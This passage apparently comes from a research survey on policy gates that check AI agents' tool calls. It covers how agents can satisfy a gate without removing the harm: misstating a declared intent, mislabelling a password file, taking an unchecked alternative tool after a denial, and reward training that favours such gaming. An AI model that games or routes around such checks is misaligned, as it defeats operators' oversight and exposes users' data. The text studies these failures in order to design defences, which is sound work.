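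*LEANGUARD* partly checks whether feedback leads to more violations that the gate misses. A language model searched the sessions for completed calls that broke the original written policy, which contains requirements that the formal rules leave out. It flagged 9.7% of sessions without a gate, 5.6% with bare denials and 6.5% with feedback. The difference between the last two is not significant (p = 0.30). With about 1,350 sessions in each condition, the effect of feedback on the share of flagged sessions could be anything from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of almost three.

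The judge also mistakenly objected to 18 activations of phone roaming because, unlike the gate, it could not see the record that the phone was abroad. Other flags identified real gaps. In one type of case, the gate had a confirmation on file that did not preserve the customer's payment limit. A separate model simulated the confirmation screen in this experiment, so the gate could hold an approval that looked valid for something the customer had not agreed to.

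Studies with planted attacks measure harm better because they check whether the attacker's goal was achieved instead of relying on the gate's verdict. Ma and colleagues and Summers and colleagues found that specific feedback did not noticeably help the attacks, which is reassuring. But the attacks used standard texts that were written in advance and not adapted to the denial messages. The measure also covers only the attacker's goal. If an agent misdescribed its own call to get the user's task done, the attack would still count as a failure and the task might count as a success.

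Davidovich and colleagues measured how much restrictions hindered agents, not whether they improved security. A restriction may hinder agents little because they can work around it, and some workarounds defeat its purpose. For example, when the strict settings blocked the main repository of packages for the programming language R, the same packages were still available from another repository on the approved list. Using the second repository is harmless if the operator trusts it, but it would defeat the purpose if the operator had blocked the first to keep those packages out. The benchmark would record a success in both cases.

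Some rules are hard for an agent to get past without complying. In a FORGE demonstration, a coding agent added a search function with a security flaw that let users insert database commands. When it tried to publish the code, the gate blocked it with the message "Edits not checked by sast_scan, static analysis required before push." The agent ran the scanner, which found the flaw. It then fixed the code and scanned it again, and the gate let it publish. The gate reads the scanner's output, so the agent could not have passed by only claiming to have run a scan. A scan from before the edit would not have counted either.

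In another demonstration, a manager asked a personal assistant agent whether a man named Alex was free that week. The draft answer mentioned doctor's appointments and stress about a client. The gate rejected it and told the agent to give only days and times. For the second attempt, the agent saw the rejected draft and the objection but no longer had Alex's private messages, so it could remove details but not look up new ones. The answer that passed gave only the times. The gate used a language model to check for private reasons, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this check could miss a medical detail in a cleverly worded answer.

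## Satisfying the gate without satisfying its intent

An agent that knows which change would get its call allowed can make that change with or without removing the harm. The experiments with denial feedback mostly counted allowed calls and successful tasks, and neither count measures whether the harm was removed.

### Gaming and improvement

Two functions define the difference between satisfying the gate and satisfying its intent. Let w be a proposed action together with all the relevant facts about it, such as what an attached file actually contains. The gate reads only the recorded fields, x(w), and returns the decision g(x(w)). The harm function h(w) is 1 if the action would cause the harm that the rule's author wanted to prevent, and 0 otherwise.

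Suppose the gate blocks an action w with h(w) = 1, and the agent changes it to w′, which the gate allows. The change is an improvement if h(w′) = 0 and gaming if h(w′) = 1.

Suppose the gate sets the password email's credentials flag from a label that the agent attaches to the file. If the agent deletes the password and updates the label, the flag changes from yes to no and h falls from 1 to 0. If the agent leaves the password in but labels the file as free of passwords, the flag also changes to no, but h stays at 1. The gate reads the same ten values in both cases, so it must return the same decision, and no new rule over those ten fields could distinguish the two emails. The counterfactual "the gate would have allowed this email without the credentials" doesn't distinguish them either, because it specifies the field's value but not how to change it.

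If there was no harm to begin with, the change is neither gaming nor improvement. For example, suppose a faulty detector flags a user's notes, which contain only "password: choose your own". If the user rewords that line to get past the detector, the decision changes but the harm h stays at 0.

### A game between Jury and Contestant

Most theory about gaming concerns decisions about people. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives every applicant 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A player called Contestant, who knows f, can then change an applicant's features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's best response is

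Δ(x) = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y)

Changing a rejection to an acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. A rejected applicant at x therefore moves to the accepted y with the lowest cost if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise stays at x.

Their opening example is a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict how well a child will do. Suppose that children from homes with at least 50 books do well, that the school admits exactly those children, and that each extra book costs 0.1. Families will buy books to get in only if the total is less than 2. A family with 31 books buys 19 more for 1.9, but a family with 30 would need to spend 2, so it buys none. The school therefore admits every child from a home that started with 31 books or more. It can correct this by raising the threshold to 69, which a family with 50 books will buy enough to reach and a family with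 49 will not. The school again admits the children it wanted, but every family with 50 to 68 books has to buy more that nobody will read.

Raising the threshold works because books cost money. If an agent can change a field for free, it can always pick the value that the rules treat most favourably. GlassGate's declared intent is such a field. R3, R5 and R7 each apply to only one declared intent, so they never stop an agent that is willing to misstate its intent.

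Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal strategies for Jury when costs have the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that under this assumption, the cost of changing between any two sets of features must be zero in at least one direction. That is plausible for books, which a family can give away, but less plausible for the recipient of an email, since whichever of two people a user wants to reach, the user loses something if the agent writes to the other. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

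A bigger problem for gates is that Jury wants to classify applicants by their original features, so every change counts as gaming. The ideal classifier would still block the email after the agent removed the password.

### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, allow for changes that do some good. They consider a target Y, such as an applicant's programming skill, and define the improvement that a classifier f brings about as

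I(f) = average Y after people respond to f − average Y before

The classifier gives people an incentive to improve if I(f) is above 0, and an incentive to game it otherwise. For a gate, Y could be 1 for a harmless action and 0 for a harmful one.

Suppose a company screens job applicants by their contributions to open-source software. The screen will make applicants more skilled if contributing improves their programming, but if skilled programmers just tend to contribute more, applicants will add contributions without getting better. Records of past applicants may fit both explanations equally well.

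Miller and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably design incentives for improvement without working out what causes what. Suppose a method finds a classifier with I(f) > 0 whenever one exists, for any target and any costs. Take two variables, A and B, with a direct causal link in an unknown direction, and suppose the method is run with B as the target and with costs that let people change only A. If A causes B, improvement is possible and the method returns a classifier. If B causes A, changing A cannot affect B, so the method reports failure. Repeating this for each link reveals the direction of every link in the system. Observational data alone cannot generally reveal these directions, so the method must have drawn on causal knowledge.

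The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average value of its effect. Miller and colleagues add that a designer can acquire causal knowledge, for example by experiment. An operator who writes a rule like R1 by hand already has some causal knowledge, because she knows how a password sent to a public address lets strangers in. A gate trained on records of past incidents has only the correlations in those records.

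A rule need not test only causes of the harm. Miller and colleagues show that a classifier that reads only an *effect* of the target can still reward improvement if changing the cause is the easier way to change the effect. The coding agent that had to pass a security scan was in this position, because it could change the scanner's report only by fixing the code. GlassGate's credentials flag is also an effect, since the password causes the harm and the flag only records its presence. Whether R1 rewards improvement depends on whether removing the password is easier than clearing the flag in some other way.

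Miller and colleagues also note that "gaming" usually means behavior that is bad from the operator's point of view. People may have legitimate reasons to influence a system that judges them, and the definition with h depends on what the rule's author regarded as harm.

### Recourse that aims at the harm

If ordinary recourse looks for the cheapest change that gets a request allowed, it will recommend gaming whenever gaming is cheaper. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, replace the condition that the decision changes with one about the world:

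minimize cost(a; x) subject to P(Y = 1 after action a, given x) ≥ γ

Improvement-focused recourse recommends actions that lead to the good outcome, Y = 1, with at least a chosen level of confidence γ, such as 0.95. In one example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops suppress a symptom and change the prediction without affecting the infection. Vaccination lowers the risk of infection, so improvement-focused recourse can recommend it.

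They compared the methods on simulated data with a known causal structure, using 200 people in each of ten runs. Where gaming was possible and easy, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse improved almost nobody's true outcome. When the model predicted programming skill, the advice from both methods was only to polish one's profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The advice from improvement-focused recourse was to get a degree or gain experience, which takes far more effort.

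König and colleagues deliberately don't require the model to accept the result, because they would rather adjust the model than withhold an improvement it would reject. If the model predicts accurately after people have acted, and accepts anyone whose estimated probability exceeds t, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), which is 90% when γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5.

A gate with fixed rules offers no such guarantee. Removing the password from the write-scope email prevents the leak, but R4 still blocks the email because it lacks authorization. Any change suggested for a gate has to both remove the harm and get the call allowed.

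### Whether advice stays valid after people act on it

When many people follow the same advice, the data about them changes, and a lender that retrains its model may then reject people who followed the advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, call such advice, or recourse, performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone the old model would have accepted after following it. For example, some programs automatically add daily contributions to a GitHub profile. If many job applicants use them, the profile no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model will give it no weight.

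If there are no hidden common causes, recourse can provably become invalid in only two ways. The first is that the advice tells people to change an effect of the target, as with the GitHub profiles. The second is that the decision or the advice depends on such an effect, even if the advice is to change a cause.

The second possibility is that the advice helps some people become qualified but stops working once the model is retrained. In their example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts them all. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom lack a certain autonomy that the model cannot observe. If they all follow the advice and earn a degree, only 18% become qualified. Once a fifth of the training data comes from this group, fewer than half of the applicants with a degree are qualified, and the retrained model rejects everyone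 who has one.

Advice to change only causes stays valid under either of two further assumptions. The first is that the unobserved influences are drawn afresh each time, like a patient's mood from day to day. The second is that they stay the same and the records before and after the action contain the same information about them, which holds for many simple models.

In five artificial settings and one based on college admissions, the researchers made it easier to change an effect than a cause. After retraining, acceptance of people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% in the admissions setting. Acceptance of people who had followed improvement-focused recourse did not change in any of the six settings.

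The operator of a gate with handwritten rules revises them after incidents. *VEPA* (2026) automates this step by using a guardrail's observed failures to update a formal policy. If an agent learns that it can send a password through a chat tool missing from R1's list, that knowledge becomes useless once an update covers the tool. Advice to remove the password remains valid as long as the rules are meant to prevent the same harm.

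Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, let the lender take people's reactions into account while it trains the model. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of features, that the lender knows how the features and the true outcome affect one another, and that the cost of a change grows with its square. The recommended action is then

a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

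where w holds the model's weights, G describes how a change in one feature spreads to the others, C holds the costs, and κ measures how easily people can change. The advice follows the weights. If the model gives weight to a feature that is cheap to change, the lender will recommend changing it, whether or not this helps the true outcome. The lender therefore retrains on people who have acted on its advice, issues new advice, and repeats this until the weights settle.

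Avasarala and colleagues prove that the weights settle if κ is small enough. On their two credit datasets, the proof covered only values of κ up to about 10⁻⁸. With full retraining, the weights settled at every value they tried on data from Taiwan, but not at 5, 10 or 15 on a partly artificial dataset. The settled models predicted outcomes better than a model trained without accounting for people's reactions, and their advantage grew with κ. This is indirect evidence that the method reduces gaming, because the experiments measured prediction loss, not how often people gamed the model.

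Agents can rewrite a call in seconds, which corresponds to a large κ, and the process is least certain to settle when κ is large. The formula for a* also doesn't contain x, so everyone receives the same recommendation. That would help little at a gate, where one email needs a password removed and another needs an authorization.

### Checks that the checked party answers

A field that the agent fills in itself is open to gaming whatever the causal structure. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove this for programs that check whether an agent has finished its work. A check on a subject s computes Q(f(s)), where f extracts a value and Q decides whether that value is acceptable. The check is self-attested if s controls f(s) whether or not s has the property in question. In that case, some subject passes the check and lacks the property:

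1. Take a subject that lacks the property.
2. Q accepts at least one value, because otherwise nothing could ever pass.
3. The subject controls f(s), so f(s) can take that value.
4. The check passes the subject.

For R5, the subject is the agent's call, and f reads the call's declared intent. An agent can therefore send personal data outside the company and still pass the rule by declaring any intent other than external_share.

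Bhardwaj and colleagues admit that the proof is trivial. The hard part is noticing that a check is self-attested, because code that reads a value looks the same whoever supplied it. An audit of their own software found three cases. In one, a rule required every passing verdict to include a reason, but it tested whether the reason was empty by calling a function that whoever wrote the verdict could redefine. In another, a test ran an installer against a stand-in that accepted every installation, including ones that real systems refuse.

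Their remedy is to "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself". GlassGate's operator could apply this by having a separate component infer the intent from the user's request. Deleting the intent condition from R5 would be easier, but the rule would then block every outside email with personal data, including one with the employee's own CV.

### When a single-field counterfactual is safe to act on

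A single-field counterfactual is safe to act on if something outside the agent's control verifies the field, and if a real change to the field removes the harm no matter how the agent makes that change.

This follows from the definitions. Suppose the agent acts on the counterfactual, and the gate records the new value and therefore allows the call. Verification ensures that the recorded value is true. Since a true change removes the harm, h(w′) = 0, and the agent has made an improvement. Without verification, the agent could change only the record. If a true change did not remove the harm, the agent could comply honestly and still cause harm.

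The table applies this test to five counterfactuals for GlassGate. The first three concern R1.

| The gate would have allowed the call with | What determines the recorded value | Does a true change remove the harm? | Safe to act on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no credentials in the file | a detector | yes | as far as the detector is reliable |
| a recipient at internal.corp | the address to which the mail goes | yes, the password stays inside | yes |
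| a different tool | the tool that the host runs | not always, since other tools may reach outsiders | no |
| elevated authorization (R4) | an administrator | yes, if the administrator reviewed the request | yes, with a review |
| another declared intent (R5) | the agent | no | no |

Operators can easily overestimate a detector's reliability. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their gates until none of 209 deliberately ruined pieces of work passed. They then froze the gates and damaged work in new ways, and 23.3% of it passed. Those gates check finished work rather than proposed calls, so the figure doesn't carry over. But an operator who has tested a detector only against known failures could overestimate its reliability by just as much.

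The phrase "however the agent brings it about" also matters, because an agent can meet a gate's condition in an unintended way without misstating anything. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' gates checked whether a ledger's debits equalled its credits and whether every transaction had a category. It computed both from the ledger, so the agent could not misstate the results. But an agent that deleted every transaction would have passed, because an empty ledger balances and has no uncategorised transactions. They repaired the gate by also requiring the original transactions to be present. Splitting an invoice into two instalments below the limit raises the same problem, because each recorded amount is true.

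### A field that is accurate but only correlated with harm

Verification alone is not enough. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of an insurer whose model rates minivans as low risk because defensive drivers tend to choose them. The insurer can verify what kind of car someone owns, but a reckless driver who buys a minivan gets a better rating and drives as recklessly as before.

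A gate could have the same fault. Suppose an operator finds that most leaks happened at night, and makes the gate block outside emails with attachments between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. The gate takes the time from a server clock that the agent cannot change. It blocks the password email at 11 p.m., and the counterfactual is that it would have allowed the email at 9 a.m.

Whether it is safe to wait until morning depends on why the leaks happened at night. If a badly configured program ran at that hour, the agent will still send the same password to the same stranger in the morning. If the security team checks outgoing mail during the day and stops leaks before delivery, waiting does reduce the harm. The time of day predicts leaks equally well in both cases, so the operator needs the kind of causal knowledge that Miller and colleagues describe.

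It may still make sense for the gate to use the field. König and colleagues (2021) suggest letting a model use such correlations but recommending only changes that affect the target. The operator could treat the late hour as a reason to escalate without ever advising agents to send later. If agents learned to wait until morning, the leaks would move to the daytime and the hour would stop predicting them.

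### Three ways an agent could learn to pass the gate

What an agent learns from an explanation within a task lasts only until the task ends, because the explanation is part of the text the model reads and the next task starts with fresh text. Some designers rely on this kind of learning. *Sapien* (2026), a system that writes a new policy for each task, returns denials to the agent so that it can correct itself without involving the user. The denial-feedback experiments show that agents act on such messages, and *LEANGUARD* found no significant rise in violations that its gate missed. Those experiments did not offer agents a choice between an honest correction and a false declaration, so they don't show how often agents would choose the false one.

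Many agents also keep notes between tasks. A note about what the gate allows could influence every later task, while the gate usually starts each task afresh. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, point out that common safeguards reset at the start of each task, so an attacker can resubmit rejected work until it gets through. If a safeguard stops 95% of attempts and its failures are independent, the chance that it fails at least once in fourteen attempts is more than 50%.

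Their own defence, LoopHarness, records rejections and allows the same work again only with an authorization issued after the rejection. Attacks that exploit what carries over between tasks succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness, compared with 88% to 98% against the other defences they tested. Agents still completed 96.9% of the corresponding harmless tasks. The experiments involved deliberate attacks, so they don't show whether an ordinary agent learns bad habits from its own denials. An operator can at least read an agent's notes and delete the ones about the gate.

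Training could have the most lasting effect. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs a model on many tasks and makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends on getting calls past the gate, deleting the password and mislabelling the file earn the same reward, and training will favour whichever the model finds more easily. The gate's verdicts alone can cause this, though including explanations in the training tasks would probably speed it up.

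The small model that explained GlassGate's decisions learned to pad its explanations. The checker behind its reward made no errors, so Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the padding to the structure of the reward. This is indirect evidence about gaming a gate, because the model was explaining a gate rather than trying to pass one, but a reward for passing a gate encourages the same kind of shortcut. The team's models did poorly on unfamiliar policies, which weakly suggests that learning to pass one gate might not help much with passing another.

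Withholding explanations would therefore not make such training safe. The developer has to either leave the gate's verdicts out of the reward or base the reward on an independent measure of whether the harm occurred. A habit learned in training is also harder to find and remove than a note, because it is spread across the model's weights.

### The reply that gaming exposes a bad rule

Supporters of open explanations can reply that if an agent can act on a true counterfactual and still cause the harm, the rule tests the wrong thing. Keeping the explanation secret leaves that fault in place for anyone who finds it by trial and error. Sharing it lets honest users report the fault so that the operator can fix it. Hardt and colleagues partly agree, saying that secrecy "is not a robust solution" because information about a classifier may leak and outsiders can often infer it from the decisions.

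The reply is convincing when a good fix is easy to make. The operator can add the chat tool to R1's list with almost no effort, and keeping the gap secret would have protected the password only until someone tried that tool.

But gaming the gate reveals a fault only if somebody notices the gaming. A gamed call looks like any other allowed call in the log, so the operator may not learn of the gap until a stranger uses the leaked password, when fixing the gate can only help prevent future leaks.

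Some rules that people can game also have no better replacement. Every detector misses something, and a model that stops using symptoms as a sign of Covid may predict infections less accurately. Hardt and colleagues accept that good performance may sometimes require secrecy. *VEPA* points out that a rule that fixes one failure can also overturn decisions that were correct before.

An operator can find many of these faults before an agent exploits them. GlassGate's eight blocking rules contain 20 conditions in total. For each one, the operator can check who verifies the field and whether removing the condition would also remove the harm. The conditions on declared intent in R3, R5 and R7 fail this check because nobody verifies the intent, and the list of tools in R1 fails because other tools can also reach outsiders. One person can do this before the gate goes into use. A model judge has no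 list of conditions, so its operator has to try altered versions of blocked requests and check whether the ones it allows would still do harm.

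## What explanations reveal, and how much to disclose

Anyone who receives an explanation of a denial, including someone trying to get past the rules, learns something about those rules. How much an operator should disclose depends on how much each kind of explanation reveals and on what people and agents do with that information.

### What a counterfactual adds to a verdict

Suppose a gate reads three yes-or-no fields of an email: whether it contains credentials, whether it has an attachment, and whether the recipient is outside the company. These fields have 2³ = 8 possible combinations of values. A policy allows or blocks each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible policies.

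Suppose someone who knows only the fields sends an email for which all three answers are yes, and the gate blocks it. The sender then knows the decision for one of the eight possible emails, which leaves 128 possible policies. If the gate also reports that it would have allowed the email without the credentials, the sender knows the decision for a second email, and 64 policies remain.

The sender could have learned the same thing by sending the second email herself. But she would have had to guess which email to try, and each wrong guess would have added a denial to her record. The counterfactual immediately shows her a field that affects the decision.

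A minimal counterfactual with two fields reveals more. Suppose the gate would have allowed the email if it had contained no credentials and gone to an internal recipient, and both changes are necessary. The sender then also knows that the gate would block the email after either change alone. This determines the gate's decisions on four of the eight emails and leaves 16 possible policies.

The counts also depend on what the sender knows beforehand. Suppose she knows that the gate blocks exactly the emails that meet one list of conditions, like GlassGate's R1. For each of the three fields, the list can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the field, so only 3³ = 27 policies are possible at the start.

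| What the sender knows | Policies left if any policy is possible | Policies left if there is one list of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The three fields | 256 | 27 |
| The gate blocked the email | 128 | 8 |
| It would have allowed the email without credentials | 64 | 4 |
| Credentials and an outside recipient are a minimal sufficient reason | 36 | 1 |
| Removing the credentials and changing the recipient are both necessary | 16 | cannot occur |

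The sufficient reason reveals the gate's decision on two emails, one with an attachment and one without. Because the reason is minimal, it also shows that neither credentials nor an outside recipient alone is enough to force a block, which reduces the number of possible rules from 64 to 36. If the gate has only one list of conditions, the reason is the complete list.

Even a denial without an explanation can reveal more than a fact about the rules. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) points out that an agent may infer something about the protected data from the denial itself and pass it on.

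### Copying a classifier from its counterfactuals

Researchers have measured this kind of leakage mainly for ordinary classifiers, such as credit models. An attacker with a good copy of a classifier can test inputs on it without the owner seeing.

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) found that counterfactuals make it much easier to copy a model. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, report that with 1,000 queries, the paper's copy of an income-prediction model agreed with the original in about 93% of cases. Wachter and colleagues had recommended giving several diverse counterfactuals for each decision because this helps applicants, but it also improved the copies further.

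Counterfactuals make it possible to copy some types of model exactly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents a method that provably reproduces every decision of a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time, or a random forest, which combines many trees. For single trees, the method needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than the earlier exact method, which did not use counterfactuals.

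This result comes closest to the case of a gate with fixed rules, because one can write such rules as a tree. But the guarantee assumes that the questioner can ask for the nearest counterfactual within any region of the inputs they choose. A gate reveals less if it returns only one counterfactual with each denial and the questioner can't choose the region.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that a single exact counterfactual can determine an entire linear model. Every case closer to the original than its nearest counterfactual gets the same decision as the original. With straight-line distance, these cases form a round ball, and only one flat boundary can touch the ball at the counterfactual without cutting through it. If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the ball has corners, and many flat boundaries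 can touch a corner, but p + 1 counterfactuals are enough to determine a model with p features. The distance measure therefore affects how many counterfactuals reveal the model, as well as which change a person sees. These theorems assume numerical features, so they don't apply directly to fields like the tool or the caller's role.

One defence is to add random noise when generating counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues report that such a method reduced copying towards the level seen without counterfactuals, while the explanations kept some of their usefulness. A gate with fixed rules is less able to use this defence, because a noisy counterfactual might include a change that would not lift the block.

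### What counterfactuals reveal about people

Counterfactuals can also reveal whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, tested this with an attacker who had a collection of released counterfactuals but no access to the model. They measured the probability that the attack ranks a random person from the training data above a random outsider, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

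On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, the attack scored between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on how the researchers generated the counterfactuals. On three larger datasets about incomes and home loans, it scored between 0.49 and 0.53. Even on COMPAS, when the attack wrongly flagged 1% of the people who weren't in the training data, it identified only 1% to 3% of those who were.

Babaei and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals leak more when they resemble training records. Their highest score doesn't fit this conclusion well, because it came from a method whose counterfactuals almost never matched a training record. Oksuz and colleagues describe similarly mixed results from an earlier attack, which scored 0.68 in one setting and close to 0.5 in several others.

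This risk concerns only gates with a trained model, because a gate with handwritten rules has no training data. A simpler problem affects every gate, because its explanations describe the request. Anyone who can read "The gate would have allowed this email without the credentials" in the log learns that the attached file contains a password. In studies of other types of explanation, attackers reconstructed people's private data from explanations written for those people. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data, with limits on who can read them and how long the organization keeps them.

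They also found little research on explanations from language models, so nobody yet knows how quickly counterfactuals would expose a model judge's behaviour.

### Denials that suggest another way

Leaked information matters most if someone acts on it. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do so without an attacker. They gave nine models 43 scenarios in which the host program refused an action for policy reasons, but a second tool could achieve the same result. When the denial contained no advice, seven of the models achieved the forbidden result in 3% to 30% of runs. When it included one sentence of recovery advice, of the kind developers write for technical faults, the same seven did so in 46% to 100% of runs.

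This is gaming as defined earlier, since the gate allowed the later call and the harm was the same. The advice resembles one of GlassGate's single-field counterfactuals for the password email, namely that the gate would have allowed a different tool. But the advice did not include what the gate would allow, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about counterfactuals. An agent might follow a counterfactual even more readily, because it sounds like permission.

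The result also helps explain why feedback looked harmless in the earlier experiments. LeanGuard's hints named requirements that the gate checked, such as the customer's confirmation, whereas the advice in this study led to a route that the gate did not check.

Lian and colleagues tested remedies on four models. Removing the advice from denials but keeping it in messages about technical faults lowered the rate for high-risk actions from 63% to 18%. When the host also kept a record of the results it had refused, regardless of the tool used, the rate fell to zero in the tested scenarios. Agents still recovered from 82% of technical faults, compared with 83% without any defence.

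Operators may be giving such advice without seeing the danger. The researchers collected 403 different denial messages from public policy files for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. At least 62 of them pointed to another way to continue.

### Secrecy and published rules

The best argument for secrecy is that an operator who publishes the exact patterns a detector searches for also reveals what the detector will miss. Some rules also contain confidential information. A rule that holds back emails about an unannounced merger would reveal the merger to anyone who read it. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, mention a car insurer whose competitors could use its pricing model without having paid to develop it.

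The counterargument comes from open design, a long-established principle of computer security that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. It goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Designs tend to leak, and faults in a published design are more likely to be found before an enemy uses them. The principle allows secrecy only for things that are easy to replace, such as keys.

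Publishing the rules also lets agents plan around them instead of discovering them through denials. But agents don't always follow rules they know. In *LEANGUARD*, agents given the written policy still carried out at least 33 calls that the formal rules forbid when there was no gate. With the gate they carried out none, because it checked each call against the shop's or airline's own records and ignored claims in the text that a customer had agreed.

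In a second benchmark, direct attacks on the agents succeeded 57.9% of the time without the gate and 5.9% with it, even though the gate named the failed rules in its denials. This is encouraging for disclosing rules, but much of the protection came from restricting the agents to reading data. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

The argument for publication applies to rules about facts the gate can verify, such as a user's role or a payment limit. An attacker who knows that payments above $1,000 need approval still has to get it, provided the gate adds up instalments. When a rule relies on a detector, the operator can publish the rule, such as a ban on sending credentials in emails to outsiders, but keep the detector's search patterns private.

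Secrecy does little to protect a self-attested field, since an agent can try every value of GlassGate's declared-intent field in a few calls. For a model judge, the operator can publish the written policy the model applies, so that users know what to expect without learning which wordings the model misjudges.

### Six levels of disclosure

For the read-scope password email, the operator could choose among six kinds of message:

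- a **bare denial**, which says only that the gate blocked the email
- the **rule name**, R1
- an **unmet obligation**, such as "remove the credentials"
- a **sufficient reason**, that the gate blocks every email with credentials to this domain
- a **single-field counterfactual**, that the gate would have allowed the email without the credentials
- a **checked repair**, an edited email that the gate has already tested and would allow

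The table rates each level. An asterisk marks a judgement that rests at least partly on measurement, and the others are inferences from the definitions.

| Level | Use for contesting | Agent's recovery | Risk of gaming | Leakage about the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | almost none | weakest* | some* | least |
| Rule name | shows which rule to dispute | some | probably low | little, if the rules are public |
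| Unmet obligation | weak, because it presumes that the block was right | better* | low if the gate verifies the obligation* | part of a rule |
| Sufficient reason | strong | unreliable if there are several reasons* | shows every condition that someone could evade | up to a whole rule |
| Single-field counterfactual | strong if it names the disputed field | good, if one exists | depends on the field, and high for a different tool* | at least one more decision* |
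| Checked repair | weak | probably best | low if the check also covers the harm | at least one more decision |

The evidence on recovery comes from denial-feedback experiments such as the one by Ma and colleagues, but none of them tested the rule name by itself. The judgement about sufficient reasons comes from GlassGate, where a request usually stays blocked after acting on only one of several reasons. Checked repairs have no asterisk because the agents in *LEANGUARD* never received them.

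The evidence on gaming is more limited. *LEANGUARD*'s comparison of policy violations supports the entry for an unmet obligation. The figures from Lian and colleagues support the entries for a bare denial and for a different tool, although their denials without advice did give policy as the cause. Leakage has been measured on ordinary classifiers, and the results may not apply to gates.

Real messages often combine levels. FORGE, the gate by Palumbo and colleagues, follows its sufficient reason with advice not to email external addresses. This advice rules out a class of similar attempts, whereas the hints that caused trouble in *From Denial to Detour* encouraged the agent to find another route. An operator who wants to help agents recover could likewise name a requirement or a limit, but never an alternative that the gate has not checked.

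No level of disclosure is best in every column. An explanation for the agent needs to state what it must do next, while one for a user who suspects a mistake needs to show why the gate blocked the call.

### Explanations that differ by recipient

An operator can explain the same denial differently to the agent, its user and the operator's security team. For the password email, the agent could be told that it must remove the credentials, with no mention of other tools. The user could see the sufficient reason and the value of every field, which she needs to spot a false alarm. The security team could see all the minimal counterfactuals, because a counterfactual that would let an agent pass without removing the harm points to a rule that needs repair.

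Giving the user and the agent separate explanations only works if the agent cannot read the user's version. An agent with access to the user's inbox will find a notice sent there, so the operator should show the notice on a page the agent cannot open. The user may still paste it into the conversation, or may be the attacker. Separate explanations make it less likely that the agent learns the details, but the gate has to remain safe if it does.

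Each version must also be true. If the agent receives an invented reason, it will pass it on to the user, who may then appeal against something that never happened.

Operators can also hide individual fields. Chowdary and Sural do this with a setting for each attribute and recipient. Suppose a company blocks outside emails from an employee it is secretly investigating. Naming the field that records the investigation would alert the employee.

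But hiding a field can backfire. In the example with three fields, suppose the gate hides the credentials field and reports that no change to the recipient or the attachment would have helped. That reveals the decisions on four of the eight possible emails and leaves 16 possible policies, whereas naming the credentials field would have left 64. If the sender knows there is only one list of conditions, she can conclude that neither visible field is on it. A message that only refers her to a human reviewer reveals less. The reviewer has to see the hidden field, because the sender can't notice an error in a value she doesn't know exists.

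Limiting the number of queries is another common safeguard, and Huang and Grote would limit how many queries people can make when testing their own counterfactuals. But Oksuz and colleagues point out that copying a model from its counterfactuals may take so few queries that it looks like ordinary use, and that an attacker can have several accounts. The attack that Babaei and colleagues tested requires no queries, only counterfactuals that other people have received.

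A query cap high enough to allow a useful appeal cannot keep the rules of a gate as small as GlassGate secret, because 50 queries cover every single-field change to a request. A cap is still useful against an agent that keeps trying variations. The operator should count the agent's attempts separately from the user's test queries, or a persistent agent could use up the queries its user needs for an appeal. The gate can also give the same counterfactual every time someone repeats a request, so repeating it reveals nothing new.

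### Recommending an action instead of explaining the rules

Vo and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a decision maker can replace other explanations with recommended actions. In their example, an insurer charges a customer with features x a premium g(x). Changing her features to x′ has a cost c(x, x′), and she wants to maximize

u(x′) = −g(x′) − c(x, x′)

A change harms her if it leaves her worse off than doing nothing, so that u(x′) < u(x). An action recommendation consists of one change x′ and the premium she would then pay. Counterfactual explanations are recommendations of this kind. The proof assumes that she either follows the recommendation or changes nothing, and that she follows it if it leaves her at least as well off:

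1. Take any explanation that leads a customer to make a change x′ that does not harm her.
2. Recommend x′ to her instead, and state the true premium.
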